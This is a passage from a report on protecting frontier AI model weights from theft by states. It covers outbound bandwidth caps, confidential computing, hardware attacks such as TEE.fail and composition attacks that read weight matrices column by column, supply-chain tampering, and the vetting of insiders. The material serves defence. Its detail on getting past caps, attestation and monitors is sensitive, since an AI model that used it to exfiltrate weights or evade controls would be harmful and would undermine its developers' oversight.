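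A leak that slow is nearly useless for stealing weights. At 31,000 tokens per second, leaking the one-terabyte model would take about 270 years, or 27 years with tenfold compression. But neither the cap nor the monitor reliably keeps small secrets inside. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, which the capped link carries in under a second. A research technique that takes up two lines of code could leak about as easily.

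The guarantee against false alarms also depends on users' prompts, the model and the software staying much as they were when the company measured the honest error rate. A company that changes its software every week would have to keep remeasuring that rate.

### Choosing the rate

The draft SL5 Standard requires the cap for weight enclaves, on the assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. If the model isn't much larger, as with a small model that serves millions of users, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls. They suggest saving capacity by having the protected model send out only a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model on the outer network would carry out.

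The draft does not specify the rate and lists the thresholds as an open question. Each laboratory is supposed to choose a rate that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, given the model's size and the expected attackers. A single number for all models would make little sense, but without an example it is hard to tell whether a laboratory could do its normal work under the cap.

Suppose the laboratory wants stealing its one-terabyte model to take at least two years. The table gives the formula's rough estimates of the highest cap the laboratory could set and how much output that cap would allow.

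| Thief's compression | Laboratory's extra measure | Highest cap (kilobits per second) | Output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 127 | 4,000 |
| 10 times | None | 12.7 | 400 |
| 100 times | None | 1.3 | 40 |
| 10 times | Compresses answers to 1.7 bits per token | 12.7 | 7,500 |
| 10 times | Verification limits hidden data to 0.5% | 2,540 | 79,000 |

If a thief could compress the weights tenfold, a laboratory that based its cap on their uncompressed size would set it ten times too high. Without extra measures, the correct cap would allow 400 tokens per second, enough for only eight copies of the model writing 50 tokens per second each. That is very little for a laboratory that wants its model to automate research.

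Relying on verification to raise the cap gives up the cap's main advantage, because a thief who gets past the verifier and can fill the whole link at 2,540 kilobits per second could take the compressed weights in less than four days. It is safer to compress the answers, keep the cap low and use verification as an additional layer. The laboratory would then have to either limit its output to a few thousand tokens per second or accept that the theft would take less time.

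### Training at more than one site

Training a model across several sites conflicts with the cap, because the sites have to exchange the data that the cap is meant to hold back. In a common arrangement, each site trains a copy of the model on different examples, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the weights. A full set of changes contains one number for every weight. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is two terabytes, which would take about 185 days to send once at 1 megabit per second.

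Under the draft's rules, couriers would have to carry these changes on encrypted storage. A courier who delivers two terabytes a day moves as much data as a constant 185-megabit-per-second connection, but the sites have to wait a day between deliveries. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps before it receives the others' changes, and by then the copies may have drifted too far apart to combine well.

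Thiergart and colleagues tentatively suggest daily deliveries for reinforcement learning, which may tolerate the wait better because the model spends much of its time attempting problems, and each site can do that separately. A laboratory that cannot make this work would have to fit each large training run into a single facility with enough power and chips.

The couriers also create a risk, because each drive may carry a complete model past the cap, protected only by encryption and the people who transport it. A thief who copies the drive still needs the key, but the key is so short that it could leave the enclave in less than a millisecond at 1 megabit per second. The weights are then safe only if the hardware inside the enclave can keep the key from an intruder.

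## Can hardware protect weights while they are in use?

A laboratory can encrypt its weights on a courier's drive or a storage server, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. A thief who cannot break the encryption can therefore wait until the weights are decrypted for use.

The industry's main answer is confidential computing, a group of hardware features that encrypt data or isolate it from the rest of the machine during processing. More than 20 leaders and specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security. The features on sale today can protect data from many intruders who break in over a network, but they are much weaker against a state that can gain physical access to the machines.

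### From the disk to the chip and back

When a laboratory starts a model, a server called the host fetches the encrypted weights from storage. In an ordinary setup, the host's main processor (CPU) decrypts them in its memory and sends them over a short link to the accelerators. Each accelerator keeps its share of the weights in memory chips inside its package. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, explains that a language model often has to reload its weights from memory for each token. Readable weights therefore stay in the accelerator for as long as the model runs.

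A large model runs on many accelerators, which exchange results over fast cables. During training, they also exchange weight updates, and the host regularly saves a copy of the current weights to storage.

| Where the weights are | What would expose them |
|---|---|
| Storage | Theft of the key; the encrypted file alone is useless |
| The host's memory | A compromised host, or a device fitted to the memory slots |
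| The link from host to accelerator | A compromised host, or a tap on the link |
| The accelerator's memory | A compromised host that can read this memory, or an opened chip |
| The accelerator's processing cores | An opened chip, or faint signals such as radio waves |
| Cables between accelerators | A tapped cable, especially during training |
| The way back to storage | A compromised host that handles the copy before encryption |

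The host is the weakest point because it handles the weights in both directions and runs the most software. If the host is inside a weight enclave, an intruder who reads the weights still has to get them past the outbound cap. Protection in the accelerator matters most when the thief can avoid the cap, as a technician with a portable drive might. It also matters when another company owns the host, such as when a laboratory rents computers from a cloud provider.

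### Checking a machine before sending it the key

Confidential computing usually starts with the CPU. Recent Intel and AMD server chips can run a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the server with its own operating system. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server never has.

The laboratory then needs to know that the sealed-off part is genuine before sending it the key to the weights. *C8s* (2026), a design for running software on such machines, describes how attestation can prove this. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that the chip's maker can vouch for. The laboratory sends the key to the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of approved software.

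A server with Nvidia accelerators produces two reports, one from the CPU and one from the graphics processor (GPU). According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the whole chain of reports passes verification. The weights can then travel encrypted from the CPU to the GPU.

The security of the weights still depends heavily on the CPU side. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the confidential virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and that it has full control over the GPU's configuration. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's software can take the weights without attacking the GPU. Attestation doesn't rule this out, because it confirms that the machine started with approved software, which can still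 contain zero-day vulnerabilities.

### Five requirements for an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even when an attacker controls everything else in the server. In their draft, the weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to part of its memory before decrypting them there. To return data, the accelerator encrypts it and then restores the host's access.

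Protecting weights in use requires five features. The table compares each with what chips on sale in 2026 provide. It draws on Thiergart and colleagues' assessment of Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation of chips, on *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), and on Nvidia's own claims.

| Feature | What the SL5 draft requires | What Nvidia's chips offer |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and attestation | A secret identity key built into the chip; firmware that only the maker can sign; proof of which firmware is running | GPUs can produce their own reports, but the CPU anchors the chain |
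| Memory isolation | The accelerator decides what the host can read, and the host cannot override it | Blackwell depends on the CPU's protected environment |
| Encrypted links | Accelerators identify each other directly and encrypt all they exchange | The older H100 leaves links between GPUs open; Blackwell encrypts them |
| Tamper protection | The chip detects physical attacks, including attacks on its processing cores, and may erase its secrets | Commercial threat models leave out physical attacks |
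| Authorised code only | The chip checks a signature on every program, down to those that do a single calculation | Blackwell's checks depend on the CPU's protected environment |

Nvidia has made the most progress on encrypted links. Its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them, and Nvidia calls it the first protected environment to cover a whole rack. The company says the rack is "now in full production". If the claims are true, a thief who tapped a cable inside the rack would get only encrypted data. But encrypted cables do not protect the weights from a compromised CPU that the GPU still relies on, or from someone who opens a chip.

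Published descriptions disagree on whether Nvidia GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 leaves this memory unprotected and that Blackwell encrypts it, while *C8s* says Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts it, without distinguishing between generations. The difference matters to a laboratory worried about attackers physically opening the chips. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that laboratories test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that the host cannot read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

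Most of this evidence concerns Nvidia's accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* found in 2025 that they were the only ones with such protection coming into large-scale use. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and a laboratory that uses those cannot assume they have the same strengths or gaps.

### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU protections that Nvidia's system relies on. Their device fits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to how these CPUs encrypt memory. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes, so an observer can spot repeated values. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice describes how the researchers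 used these repetitions to build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to readable ones, and lists several current generations of Intel's server chips as affected.

The researchers recovered cryptographic keys this way, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy (The Hacker News, 2025). This is worse than reading one server's memory, because a thief with such a key can forge a report that an unprotected machine is protected. A laboratory that believed the report would send that machine the key to the weights. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks GPU attestation, because Nvidia's system depends on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

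The device uses cheap, off-the-shelf electronics. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. A software update could not remove the underlying weakness, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that the makers would have to change the CPU's encryption circuits. A remedy is possible in principle, since an earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted this class of attack by varying the encryption with every write.

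This danger depends on who can reach the server. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, since someone has to install the device on each one. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) responds to this kind of defence by arguing that physical access is exactly what the technology should withstand. Both points are fair. A laboratory with its own guarded building loses one of several layers of protection, but one that rents servers may have bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the owner's technicians, and it now has to trust them again.

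Guards at the laboratory also can't stop a state from buying the same model of server and taking as long as it needs to extract the attestation key. The laboratory therefore has to keep a register of its own machines and reject attestation reports from any other, even if the maker's signature is valid.

Researchers have also attacked GPUs directly. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, in which a program reads parts of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring parts. The researchers flipped a bit in the table that controls which memory each program may use, which gave them control of the GPU and, through it, the host. Earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs had only corrupted other programs. The paper's peer reviewers noted that the team had shown the complete attack on only one GPU and had simulated the bit flips on the others.

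*PAGE404* (2026) found a leak in Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which joins a CPU and a GPU. Different customers can rent separate partitions of the GPU, but the partitions share the hardware that moves data between CPU and GPU memory, and information can leak from one partition to another through it. The paper's reviewers wanted stronger evidence of harm, such as recovery of a language model's inputs or outputs, so the demonstrated leak falls short of stealing weights.

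These GPU attacks require the attacker to run their own code on the GPU. A weight enclave that runs only signed code and does not share its accelerators would block the direct way to do this. The attacks are more worrying for commercial clouds, where customers run their own programs on shared machines.

### Permitted steps that add up to a theft

Checking every program's signature doesn't stop a compromised host from choosing which approved programs run and in what order. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, which combine individually authorised operations to get data out. They say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent these attacks.

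Suppose an accelerator can only load a list of numbers from the host, multiply the list by one layer's weights, and return a result to the host. In a normal run, the numbers pass through every layer and the host receives a single token. A compromised host could instead request the result after the first layer.

If the layer's weights form a matrix *W*, and the host sends a list with a 1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere, written *e*<sub>*j*</sub>, then

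*W* × *e*<sub>*j*</sub> = column *j* of *W*

For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the host needs 10,000 such lists to read all 100 million weights. It can then do the same with the next layer. Each operation is allowed on its own, and a signature check would pass every time.

Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible answers. One is to have the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations as well as their signatures. In the example, the firmware would release a result only after the numbers had passed through every layer. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, works this way and also removes the laboratory's need to trust the CPU. A laboratory cannot add such checks to a commercial chip without the chipmaker's help.

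The other answer is to fuse the steps into one larger program. The host can start the program and collect the token, but cannot stop it after the first layer. The laboratory has to verify that each fused program leaks nothing, alone or in combination with the others. This approach doesn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it makes more work for the laboratory's engineers.

Both methods suit a finished model, which performs the same steps for every token. Training code changes often, and each change would need a new check. Research into a model's inner workings is harder still, because researchers want to see the intermediate results that the rules withhold. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the two methods are feasible for such work.

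A model's outputs can reveal something about its weights even when the program runs in full and nobody has altered it. Researchers have extracted part of several OpenAI models this way. A verified program therefore also has to limit what it returns.

### A module that never releases the weights

Gekker and colleagues doubt that confidential computing on ordinary processors can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. Even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. They propose a secure weight module, a more detailed version of RAND's idea for a tamperproof device. The specialists they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance, but neither it nor confidential computing made the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

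The module would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a sealed case. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to copy data. The laboratory would write the weights once into a dedicated area of memory. Inputs, intermediate results and outputs would use a separate area, and fixed circuits between the two would carry only what the calculation needed. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip performed an invalid operation.

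This simplicity would make formal security proofs more practical than they are for an ordinary GPU. The composition problem also becomes easier, because the host can no longer assemble its own sequence of operations.

The design still needs several things that nobody has built:

- an accelerator that can only run finished models, preferably with less than a 10 per cent loss of performance
- a case that resists state-level attacks on its wiring, power supply and radio emissions, and erases its contents if someone breaks in
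- an interface whose answers reveal too little about the weights for a thief to reconstruct them, for instance by returning a few likely tokens instead of the probabilities of all of them
- a way to update the module and manage its keys without creating a new opening.

FIPS 140-3, the existing American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic devices, was not written to counter attacks by states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing resistance to state-level attackers would take 18 months to four years. Work that began in mid-2026 would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030, and the complete module would also need the other parts. The SL5 Task Force could still have a complete module in time for its target of 2028 or 2029, but this is unlikely.

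Repairs may be a bigger problem than the schedule. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A technician can replace a part in an ordinary server, but a module that erases itself when opened has to be replaced whole. The alternative is to let technicians open machines that hold readable weights, which gives a state a reason to recruit the technicians.

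The proposed module would protect models in use but not in training, because the laboratory writes the weights only once. It also would not prevent distillation, which Gekker and colleagues consider unsolved. Within these limits, it is the most convincing proposal for accelerators that a state may be able to access physically, because its protection does not depend on a large body of software.

### Tampering before delivery

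All these protections depend on the laboratory receiving the chip it ordered. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who changes a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other mechanism. A state has several opportunities to tamper with a server's parts, which pass through designers, factories, assemblers and shippers, often in several countries. It can recruit someone at any of these stages, intercept a shipment, or own the supplier, as American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG.

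Attackers can also target the small management computer inside a server, which lets staff restart and update the server remotely. This computer works independently of the main operating system and can change how the server starts. Guo and Tomlinson describe malicious start-up software that survives a complete reinstallation and a new hard drive. The security company Lava Labs ranks tampering with firmware and hardware as the most severe risk to AI data centres, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. Lava Labs adds that a shortage of GPUs pushes some builders towards processors with weaker isolation. The ranking is one company's judgement, but a buyer who has waited months for chips is less free to reject a suspicious delivery.

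The SL5 draft's measures against these risks catch different things:

| Measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of approved suppliers, extended to their subcontractors | Counterfeits and careless or unknown suppliers | A reputable supplier that a state has infiltrated |
| Screening of the supplier's staff | Some people with suspicious ties or records | A recruit with a clean record |
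| X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests | Added parts, swapped chips and crude changes | A small change inside a chip with billions of transistors |
| Tests of security features | Missing or broken protections | A back door that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal |
| Attestation | Unapproved firmware | A changed circuit that runs approved firmware |

A close look at a chip's internal wiring usually destroys the chip, so a laboratory can inspect only a sample. This helps only if the attacker has tampered with many chips. Suppose a laboratory buys 100,000 accelerators and a state has altered 100 of them. If the laboratory inspects 100 at random, it has about a 10 per cent chance of picking an altered one. It would have to inspect about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the state altered only ten, inspecting 3,000 would give a 26 per cent chance. These figures assume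 that the inspectors recognise the change.

A state that alters a single accelerator can reach only the share of the weights that passes through it, and may not know which server the laboratory will install it in. The state can avoid this by putting a back door in the design of every chip, but inspectors and other customers then have more chances to find it.

Buying from several makers can help or hurt security, depending on how the laboratory uses the parts. Suppose a state has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of two makers. If traffic has to pass through an encryption device from each, the state must corrupt both makers, and its chance is 1 per cent. But if the laboratory runs complete copies of the model on both makers' accelerators, corrupting either maker is enough, and the chance rises to 19 per cent. Using several types of accelerator protects a laboratory against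 shortages and against a flaw that would stop all its work at once, but a single well-examined type may be better for keeping weights secret.

A back door in an accelerator inside a weight enclave must also get the weights past the outbound cap and the shielding around the racks. Tampering is therefore most dangerous in the few devices that enforce the cap. These devices are simpler than GPUs, and a laboratory needs far fewer of them. It could have them custom-built, inspect every one, and take some apart to compare them with the design, but it can't inspect 100,000 accelerators as thoroughly.

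## Can insiders working for a state be stopped?

People have to repair the accelerators, approve the code that runs beside the weights, and install the devices that limit outgoing data. A state that recruits one of these people starts with permissions that an outside attacker might spend years trying to get. A company can probably stop a single recruit from taking the weights if nobody can copy them alone. It is much harder to stop several recruits who work together, or one who only wants to pass on research techniques.

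### How a state gets a person inside

Bribery is the simplest way to recruit an insider. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged With Helping Saudis Spy on Critics*, American prosecutors alleged that Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter in 2014 and 2015, received $300,000 in cash and a watch worth at least $20,000 for giving Saudi Arabia private details of users who had criticised its government. A court convicted him in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, but a second accused employee had left the country before prosecutors could charge him. AI engineers may earn too much for $300,000 to tempt them, but a state could offer one of them $50 million, which is only 5% of the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation. It can also disguise the bribe as a salary or an investment in the engineer's next company.

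A state can use extortion on people whom money does not tempt, by threatening to reveal a secret or to harm relatives who live within its reach. It can search stolen personal data to find such people. The Cipher Brief lists the 2015 theft of security clearance files on more than 20 million American federal employees, and a breach at the credit agency Equifax that exposed the finances of about 145 million people. The article comes from people who sell secure communications, and it gives no example of a state using these records against an AI laboratory. But the records would show who is in debt, and the clearance files are among the most sensitive the government keeps on its staff.

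A state can also send its own candidate to apply for a job. This takes longer, but the candidate may have a genuine degree, real skills and no suspicious history for a background check to find. If the state sends 20 candidates and each has a 5 per cent chance of a job offer, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets an offer.

Sometimes the state puts pressure on an organisation instead of a person. A government can order a company on its territory to admit a certain technician, or threaten the business of a supplier that refuses to cooperate. It has far more influence over a data centre in its own country than over one abroad. The Straits Times reports that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI firm, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI and is working with it on a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. The newspaper reports no misuse of either arrangement.

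Finally, the company may give the person access for a legitimate purpose, as it does with visiting researchers, auditors, officials of a customer government and engineers from a partner firm. Someone who misuses this access does not have to get past a guard or a login page, and their first log entries will look normal.

### Cloud staff, contractors and executives

Some of the people who can reach the weights are not employees of the laboratory. A cloud provider's technicians replace parts in the servers it rents out, and contractors install cables, clean buildings and guard doors. Laboratories do not always make clear which of these people their security promises cover.

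In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but not against insiders with access to systems that process the weights. A critic argued that Anthropic could not keep this promise on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Executives at one of these companies could approve a theft, and their staff could physically reach the machines that ran Anthropic's models. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, but pointed out that Anthropic's promise made no exception for unlikely attacks.

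Anthropic's staff answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions for partners. The company would not discuss its arrangements with any particular partner. Staff also answered that the critic's scenario was out of scope, because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. On this reading, an "insider" could work for a partner company.

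The critic replied that most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own employees. The critic estimated that the wider meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise instead of 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee denied that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But he admitted that he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems that process weights, when he had understood it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves. He said he would ask for clearer wording in the next version.

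Anthropic's answers are consistent if ASL-3 covers cloud technicians without authorisation and excludes the few who have it. That would be a sensible rule, but the policy did not state it. A technician with no right to read the weights may still be able to open the server that holds them, and the TEE.fail attack showed how someone with that access could extract keys from a supposedly protected machine. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop such a technician, because the company keeps the details secret.

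Executives rarely handle the files, but they can grant exceptions, choose who gets access and dismiss people who object. Requiring two approvals gives little protection if one approver decides the other's bonus. The second approver should therefore work outside the first one's chain of command, and no executive should be able to suspend the rule alone. Anthropic's recommendation that developers withstand even their own chief executive would require safeguards like these.

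### A conviction at Google and a charge at OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about its AI supercomputers to a personal account, according to The Cipher Brief. According to the indictment described in WRAL's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets for Chinese Firm*, a Chinese technology company paid him $14,800 a month from June 2022, plus a bonus and shares, without his managers' knowledge. He also sought money for his own company at an investor conference in Beijing, where he said that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

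Google discovered the theft and referred it to the authorities, as Newser's *Ex-Google Engineer Stole AI Trade Secrets for China* (2024) reports. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024 and later searched his personal accounts, which held more than 500 confidential files, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024). In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

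The documents described the machines Google trains models on, and there is no report that Ding took any weights. Nineteen months passed between the first alleged payment and the FBI's search. Google may have noticed him before the search, but it still lost the documents.

The OpenAI case has not reached trial. On 30 September 2026, the company's staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team, of putting it there about two days earlier. According to the complaint, summarised in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, cameras had recorded him near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, and he had used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and where executives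 were. On 5 October, a camera allegedly filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television. Security staff found a similar device the same day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

OpenAI says it used its own models to study the recorder and trace it to an employee. It also says it has "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). This is the company's own account, given early in the investigation.

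Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. In October, they alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They left open whether he wanted to help himself, a foreign government or both. By November, they had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, the judge then released him on a $1 million bond.

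At the same hearing, prosecutors said one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. An engineer may have such material for his work, so having it does not prove theft. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors also objected that the defence was treating the investigation as complete. The court has scheduled the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

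This is therefore not a proven case of state espionage. If the allegations are true, they show how an ordinary employee could record secret discussions without touching a protected computer. The conference room had no camera when he allegedly installed the recorder, and the investigation began because someone found it, not because his searches raised an alarm. Recordings of meetings could reveal research techniques or the names of people worth recruiting, but they could not contain terabytes of weights.

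These two cases are weak evidence of how a skilled intelligence service would behave. Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to a room of investors, and the recorder at OpenAI was somewhere anyone servicing the television might look.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had infiltrated both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no evidence for his claim, so it is only his opinion. He may have learned on the job how lightly the companies vetted their staff, but he would not normally have learned whom China had recruited.

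It is plausible that a large AI company employs someone working for a foreign state. If a company has 5,000 employees and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working for one, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. If only 20 employees can copy the weights, the same odds give a 1 per cent chance that the group includes a spy. The risk to the weights depends on how many people can copy them and how the state chooses its recruits.

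### Fewer people who can copy

A company can reduce the number of insiders able to steal its weights by using the kind of interface RAND describes, which lets researchers use the model but not read its weights. A few custodians could still copy the weights or help someone else do it, including the engineers who maintain the interface, the people who manage encryption keys or sign code for the enclave, and the technicians who open the machines. RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people to make copies, but a company that counts only those people may miss a technician or the administrator of its approval system.

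A company can restrict its weights more tightly than its other secrets, as OpenAI appears to do. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to its main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. If so, the wide access mostly puts OpenAI's techniques at risk, rather than its weights.

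Monitoring is meant to catch insiders who misuse the access they still have. A company can log who handles the weights, which commands they run and when they enter the building, then look for unusual behaviour. But spies are rare, so most alarms will be about honest people. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its system flags 80 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of honest staff each year. It will flag about 20 honest employees and one or two spies, so each alarm has roughly a 7 per cent chance of being right. That justifies a discreet look at the logs, but not accusing someone or ending their career.

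A faster defence is to require a second person's approval for some actions. This can stop a theft before the weights leave, whereas monitoring may reveal it only afterwards.

### What a second signature adds

Dual authorisation means that two people must approve a sensitive action, such as copying the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations on protected models. They also require two-person integrity in Red Zones, so nobody is there alone. Dual authorisation protects against actions taken on a computer, while a second person in the room can see someone open a server or pocket a drive.

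Suppose each custodian has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With *n* custodians, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

and the chance that at least two are is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>*n*−1</sup>

| Custodians | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

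If one custodian can steal the weights alone, cutting the number of custodians from 100 to 20 lowers the risk of theft from 63 to 18 per cent. If a theft requires two custodians, the same cut lowers the risk from 26 to 1.7 per cent. Reducing the number of custodians and requiring a second signature therefore work much better together than separately.

The company can do better still by choosing the second approver at random. If two of 20 custodians are spies and one of them asks to copy the weights, the request has only a 1 in 19 chance of going to the other spy rather than to an honest colleague.

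That colleague has to check requests carefully. If honest approvers accept a well-disguised malicious request one time in ten, a spy who can make ten such requests has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through without any accomplice, and the arithmetic in the table no longer applies. A company can reduce this danger by keeping requests that need approval rare, so that each one stands out, and by investigating refusals instead of letting the requester try again.

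The two approvals must also come from two people, not just two accounts. The Indian Express reports that three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the main code store. An intruder who controls two custodians' accounts could give both approvals. Physical security keys make this harder because each custodian has to be present to use one. The approval system's administrator is another weak point if they can add a custodian or turn off the two-approval rule, because the state would then need to recruit only that person.

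### When a state chooses its recruits

When a state is recruiting custodians, one custodian's betrayal is unlikely to be independent of another's. A state that knows it needs two custodians will keep looking until it has two, and its first recruit can tell it which colleagues have debts or a grievance. Several custodians may also share a weakness, such as working for the same contractor or having relatives in the same country. Independence is a reasonable assumption for accidents, or for a company worried that a few employees might become angry or greedy for unrelated reasons.

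Suppose the state picks the five most vulnerable of the 20 custodians and approaches them one at a time, stopping once two have agreed. If each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the state has a 26 per cent chance of getting two recruits. Under random compromise, the figure for the same 20 custodians was 1.7 per cent. Having 20 custodians instead of 100 helps the company here only in that the state may find fewer easy targets among them.

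The state is vulnerable because it has to reveal itself to people who might refuse. If half of those who refuse tell the company, and a single report is enough to stop the operation, the state's chance of success falls from 26 to about 10 per cent. The company should therefore encourage reports. Custodians should know whom to call, and should be able to admit an embarrassing secret or a threat to their family without losing their jobs. Both figures would be higher if the state could guess who will refuse.

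Keeping custodians' names secret would also help, although colleagues usually know who they are. A company can rotate the role, but this increases the number of people who have had access and could later describe the defences.

### Five tiers of trust

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to sort staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail. The standard describes how the requirements rise from the lowest level to the highest, and SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* specifies how often the company must repeat the checks.

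| Requirement | At SenL-1 | At SenL-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the employee and with referees, which also apply at SenL-4 |
| Repeat screening | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of what the person does in restricted systems |
| Duties | A standard non-disclosure agreement | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the job |

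A company must also repeat the screening when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raises a concern. It may give new staff provisional access before their screening is complete, as long as it adds other safeguards until then.

Sorting people this way lets a company spend most of its effort on the few who could do the most damage. But the top tier, SenL-5, may not stay small. Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone. If hundreds of researchers use those terminals every day, the company must either give them all its deepest vetting or find enough cleared escorts. Most of these researchers would not be able to copy the weights, so a company should keep a separate, much shorter list within SenL-5 of the custodians who could.

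The difference in rescreening is also modest. If someone becomes a spy at a random time between two checks, the next check comes nine months later on average at SenL-1 and six and a half months later at SenL-5. The two and a half months gained are useful, but a custodian could attempt a theft in one night. Most of the extra protection at SenL-5 must therefore come from monitoring and dual authorisation.

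### What private vetting can miss

Thiergart and colleagues say the tiers are as close to government clearance as private companies can feasibly get, but they do not know whether that is enough for SL5.

RAND describes up to six steps in American government vetting. After a conditional job offer, the candidate completes a questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints. Officials do an initial screening and then a background investigation, which may include an interview. They then decide whether the candidate is eligible, and may enrol successful candidates in continuous vetting. A company can copy the outline of this process, as the Task Force's interviews with referees do. But it lacks the government's powers of investigation and has no access to what intelligence agencies know about a foreign intelligence service's officers and methods. It may therefore accept an excellent reference from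 a candidate's former professor without discovering that the professor works for that service.

The Task Force is therefore developing two versions of its highest-level vetting. Companies could run one on their own, though government information would help them greatly. The other would rely on official investigators and might need new legal authority.

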